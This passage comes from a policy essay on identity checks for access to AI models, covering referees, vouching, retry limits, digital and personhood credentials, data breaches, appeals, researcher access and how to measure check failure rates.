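The check mostly delays attackers' access to the strongest tools by a few months. In cybersecurity that delay can matter a great deal, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws, but they need to get access quickly. If the delay were six months and a hospital's security team waited two months for approval, the team would lose a third of its advantage.

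A check might also lengthen the lag. If the distillation accusations against Chinese developers are right, keeping those developers out slows the development of models that everyone can later download.

Once anyone can download a model with a given ability, a step-up check for that ability loses most of its purpose, and the provider should drop it. Lowering compute thresholds each year to keep covering models with the abilities of 2023 also makes little sense when people can already download one. A government would do better to base its threshold on what the best open-weight models can't yet do, and accept that the threshold may rise as well as fall.

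Even then, a customer can download a capable model and train it further for a special purpose. That usually takes a small fraction of the compute needed to build the model, so it would stay below any threshold meant for frontier training.

Strict checks may also push people towards models that nobody monitors. CGAP notes that, in banking, FATF's revised guidance treats financial inclusion as a protection against crime because it brings people into supervised services. An AI company can investigate a suspicious account, close it and warn other companies, but it won't know about someone who runs a downloaded model at home instead.

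## Making checks easier for legitimate users to pass

A provider that has decided to check a customer can still choose how hard the check is to pass. In terms of the earlier inequalities, it wants to lower c, the total cost to a legitimate user, without lowering m, what an organised evader pays for each further account. Evaders can also use any extra route the provider offers for passing the check, so most such routes need a limit on how often one person can use them.

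### Other ways to prove the same thing

NIST rewrote its identity guidelines for federal agencies in 2025, and companies may adopt them voluntarily. The volume on identity checks, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), lets providers check people online without staff, on a video call with a trained agent, or on site. Someone who gets stuck online can take a code to an office and continue from the same point.

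Providers should also offer a trusted referee, a trained person who can decide cases that the normal procedure can't. If a newly married applicant's name no longer matches the database, the referee can look at the marriage certificate. Under the guidelines, referees can also help homeless people, victims of identity theft and people who have lost their papers in a disaster. The referee must record the evidence and the reasons for a refusal.

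Calls with a referee need not cost much. In the earlier estimate, about 26,000 honest people in a million still failed after three attempts. If each then had a 20-minute call with a referee who costs $30 an hour, the company would spend $260,000, or 26 cents per person checked. The food-stamp experiment in Pennsylvania found that people do use help when they get it. Good evidence on how accurately referees decide is hard to find, though.

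Evaders will ask for a referee too, and some will be good at winning sympathy. But each attempt with a referee takes 20 minutes of somebody's time, which raises m compared with uploading a stolen photo. The guidelines tell providers to train referees to spot coercion and to give them a summary of any failed fraud checks. On video calls, staff should make unexpected requests, such as moving an object in front of the face, to expose AI-made video.

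#### Vouching

An applicant without enough documents can bring a reference who knows them and can confirm who they are. The reference must pass a check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the provider keeps a record of the link between them. An AI company could let a lecturer vouch for a student, or an employer for a contractor.

A university could also automatically confirm to an AI company that a student is enrolled when the student signs in through the university's login page. It wouldn't need to send the student's name. This confirmation would be more up to date and harder to forge than a student card, which Anthropic does not accept.

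Vouching is risky because one careless or corrupt voucher can admit hundreds of people, and evaders already exploit educational accounts. A company could let each person vouch for at most ten others and recheck all ten if one turns out to be an evader. Someone who wants 1,000 accounts would then need 100 vouchers who have each passed a check. Vouching does little for a researcher between jobs unless the company also accepts a professional society or a former colleague as a voucher.

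A provider can also accept weaker evidence of identity and watch the account more closely. The volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* on managing risk (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a payment service that accepts weaker documents and reviews those users' transactions more strictly.

#### How many attempts to allow

Letting users retry is the simplest second route after a failed check. NIST's limits on errors indicate how much retrying can help. Software that tests documents may reject up to 10% of genuine ones and accept up to 10% of fakes. Face matching may reject at most 1% of genuine users, and the test for a live person must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool it.

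If these errors are independent, a service that only just met the limits would refuse about 11% of honest users on their first attempt (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), close to the 10.5% that the best service refused in the study by Fatima and colleagues. An evader with a fake card and a fake face would get through at most 0.7% of the time (0.1 × 0.07), rising to about 2% with three attempts and about 50% with a hundred. Honest users gain most from the second and third attempts, so a provider could allow three and then send the person to a referee.

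Error rates for people of a particular sex, age or skin tone must also be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The algorithm mentioned earlier, with a false match rate for Black women ten times that for white men, would almost certainly fail this requirement.

### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

A person who has passed one good check shouldn't have to repeat it for every company, and a digital credential lets them reuse the result. An issuer, such as a government, checks the person once and puts a digitally signed file on their phone. The signature is a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can verify, so a company can tell that the file is genuine without photographing anything.

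The holder can also show one fact and withhold the others. In one common method, the issuer adds a long random number to each fact, such as the name, date of birth or nationality, and turns the result into a short code that nobody can convert back into the fact. The issuer then signs the list of codes.

To prove nationality, the holder sends the signed list, the word "French" and the random number paired with it. The company repeats the calculation and checks that the resulting code is on the list. It learns nothing about the date of birth, because it can't test a guess without the random number paired with that date.

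The signed list looks the same every time, so two companies that compare lists can tell they share a customer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The phone does a calculation that proves to the company that the holder has a validly signed credential with the right nationality, without sending the list or the signature.

The main gain for identity checks is that a signature replaces checking whether a photographed card is genuine, which was the weakest step in the government's tests. The main risk is that reuse spreads mistakes. If a thief persuades the issuer to put somebody else's identity on the thief's phone, every company that trusts the issuer will accept it.

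#### Europe's wallets are late

The European Union is trying to make identity checks easier by legally requiring every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that can hold an identity card, a driving licence and education records. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information systems authority (RIA), using the wallet is voluntary and generally free, and people can still use other electronic IDs.

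EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to launch a digital identity wallet. Early in the year the EU's cybersecurity agency said that no country had deployed or certified one, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. By mid-September three of the 27 countries had launched one, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that in December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The official may not have counted the three early launches because those requirements were unfinished.

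Digital rights groups raise a more basic objection, warning that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). A credential that looks the same to every company, like the signed list above, could allow such tracking.

Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs either, including those in phone wallets. It doesn't explain why, but its check relies on photographs, and a photograph of a phone screen proves very little. To accept a digital licence, Anthropic or Persona would have to verify its digital signature. They could start with passports, since most now contain a chip with signed data that many phones can read.

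### One credential for each person

Some services only need to know that each account belongs to a different human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group that included OpenAI and Microsoft staff, proposes a credential that proves only this. Under the proposal, an issuer may give each eligible person only one credential, and nobody may be able to trace the holder's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services work together.

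One way to meet the second requirement is to store a secret number on the holder's phone. When the holder joins a service, the phone combines this number with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. The person always gets the same pseudonym at that service but a different one at every other service, with no visible connection between them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a credential the issuer approved.

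An AI company could use this to allow one account per person. An honest user who already has a credential could sign up in seconds, while an evader would need another person's credential for each additional account. A lot depends on how much people would charge to lend out their credentials. In the earlier example, an account was worth $50 to the evader and the fixed cost was $9,000. If people charged $60 to lend a credential, the evader would lose money on every account. At $10, the evader would break even at 225 accounts, only slightly more than the 200 needed without the credential requirement.

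A banned user also can't come back with a new email address. This helps keep evaders out, but it makes a mistaken ban much worse, because an honest user can't start again either.

The credential doesn't show nationality, employer or presence on a sanctions list, so it can't replace the checks for security work or large rentals of compute. The American security agencies advise AI companies to share information about suspicious customers, but the companies couldn't use the pseudonyms to do this. The credential is best suited to stopping one person from running a thousand ordinary accounts.

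Adler and colleagues assume that AI cannot appear in person or break the best cryptography. The particular method an issuer uses could still be broken, so issuers need a way to replace it. Adler and colleagues also want people to have a choice of issuers, such as a tax authority or a body that uses biometrics. But someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts with a service, unless it accepted only one issuer or the issuers could detect duplicates. A person whom no issuer recognises would have no account at all, a risk the paper lists under equitable access.

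### Stolen identity records

Checks that collect documents also create records that thieves want. In September 2026 IDScan, which checks IDs for banks, gun stores and cannabis retailers, confirmed that an intruder may have copied customers' data from its cloud platform. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reports that a marketplace with ties to Russia was selling access to scans of about 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, 10 million identity cards and more than three million travel documents.

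Many of the people affected were unlikely to find IDScan's announcement because IDScan had told search engines not to list the page. The company did offer them free credit monitoring.

A breach like this also weakens other companies' checks. A stolen scan gives an evader a real person's name, licence number and photograph, enough to make a fake card whose details match the official records. NIST's partial remedy is for the provider to send a notice to a confirmed postal address or phone number after each successful check, explaining how to dispute it. The notice gives victims of identity theft a chance to report the account and requires nothing from honest users.

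The number of people at risk is roughly the number checked each month multiplied by the months the company keeps their records. A service that checks a million people a month would put 36 million at risk if it kept images for three years, and one million if it deleted them after a month. NIST requires providers to publish how long they keep biometric data, such as face images, and how they delete it. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps data on Anthropic's users, but Anthropic's help page refers readers to the privacy policy instead of stating the period.

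Banks found many AI-made documents by rechecking old images, so a company that deletes ID images early may miss some forgeries. A company could keep the images for a few months, then keep only the result of the check and a coded form of the document number, which would let it notice if the same card is used on a second account.

Short retention doesn't restore users' anonymity while the account is open. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and violence at home, and some live under governments that punish dissent. Once the company can connect an account to a legal name, a court or an intruder may be able to do the same. NIST's guidelines allow anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service doesn't need to know who someone is. Ordinary chatbot use mostly seems to fit that description.

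### After a refusal

Some honest people will fail every available check, so they need a way to challenge the result. Temoshok and colleagues require a complaints procedure that is easy to find, lets people track their complaint, and includes an impartial review of the evidence. Staff must be able to overrule automated decisions. Temoshok and colleagues also call for quick decisions but set no deadline. Anthropic's help and appeal forms don't come with a deadline either.

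An honest user who is refused without explanation has to guess what went wrong, but a detailed explanation may show an evader what to change. A provider can safely tell people that the photo was unreadable, the card had expired or the name didn't match, since anyone could work that out. If it suspects a forgery, it can say so and let a referee vouch for the user, without revealing which detail raised the suspicion. If it has refused someone because of nationality or location, it should tell them, because retaking the photo won't help.

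A deadline for deciding appeals only helps if the company faces a consequence for missing it. An overworked team could also meet the deadline by rejecting every appeal. One remedy is to give users limited access while their case is open, so that the company shares the burden of delay.

Evaders could then appeal just to gain time. To prevent this, the value of the temporary access should be less than the cost of opening another account:

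**w × T < m**

Here w is what a day of temporary access is worth to an evader, T is the number of days the company takes to decide, and m is again the cost of each further account. If m is $5 and the company takes ten days, a day of access must be worth less than $0.50 to an evader. If the company decides in two days, the limit rises to $2.50, so it can allow more access. It can also allow more to a customer who has paid for years, because such an account would be expensive for an evader to build up.

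### Access for researchers

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour can easily look like evaders. To find out whether a model will help with a break-in, they have to ask it to. Monitoring may then flag their account, and a ban can end the project.

Anthropic has made access for security work easier to request. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October for security professionals who qualify, with fewer blocks than Anthropic's standard models, which stop most cybersecurity work. Security teams can apply for the level that suits them, and all three include Claude Mythos 5.1. By contrast, Anthropic itself chose who could use the first Mythos model.

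Legitimate users depend on good decisions as well as a good application form. Figures on how long applicants to such programmes wait, or how many are turned down, are hard to find. Companies could publish both without helping evaders. They could report large firms, small firms and people working alone separately, because an overall median wait of three days could hide a wait of two months for independent researchers.

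Researchers have also asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules. Under these rules, testers might have to leave other people's data alone and report a flaw to the company before publishing it. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws.

A company's promise to protect researchers' accounts works better if researchers register and describe their tests beforehand, because evaders could otherwise claim to be researchers once they are caught. Registration would only require the company to contact researchers before closing their accounts, and need not unlock any dangerous abilities. But if the company keeps the register, it can be slow to admit its critics. A group of universities could run it instead and hear appeals, though this would need funding.

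### Measuring how well a check works

Temoshok and colleagues recommend that providers record how many people pass, fail and give up, at which step they fail, and how long complaints take to resolve. They also recommend comparing these results between groups, for example by region, age or sex, because an average can hide differences between them, as this invented example shows.

| | Started | Passed | Failed | Gave up |
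|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 600 (6%) | 400 (4%) |
| Country B | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Both | 11,000 | 9,700 (88%) | 800 (7%) | 500 (5%) |

NIST also suggests an adjusted failure rate that allows for suspected fraud, but this rate can hide failures by honest users. Suppose the company suspects fraud in 100 of country A's failures and 150 of country B's. Subtracting those leaves 500 failures in A and 50 in B, which is 5% of applicants in each country, so the problem in country B seems to have disappeared. But if the software reads country B's identity cards poorly, most of those 150 people may be honest.

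The company could estimate how many of its refusals are mistakes by picking 200 refused applicants at random and having staff investigate each one. If 150 turned out to be genuine, then about 75% of all refusals were mistakes, give or take six percentage points. Arkansas and New York never collected this figure. It would still leave out people who never started an application.

Outsiders can also test a check, as researchers did when they wrote to company-formation firms. Volunteers from different countries could apply to AI companies under their own names with their own documents, and record how long it took and whether they passed. Researchers would need about 435 volunteers in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 10% failure rate. Tests with forged documents need the company's permission, since using them without it may be a crime.

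A company can use the same approach to test an easier route before adding it. It could offer a referee to a random half of the people who fail and nothing new to the rest, then count how many extra people get in and how many of their accounts it later closes for abuse. If 1,000 more people got in and the company closed five of their accounts within six months, it could estimate that it had gained about 200 honest users for each evader it let in.
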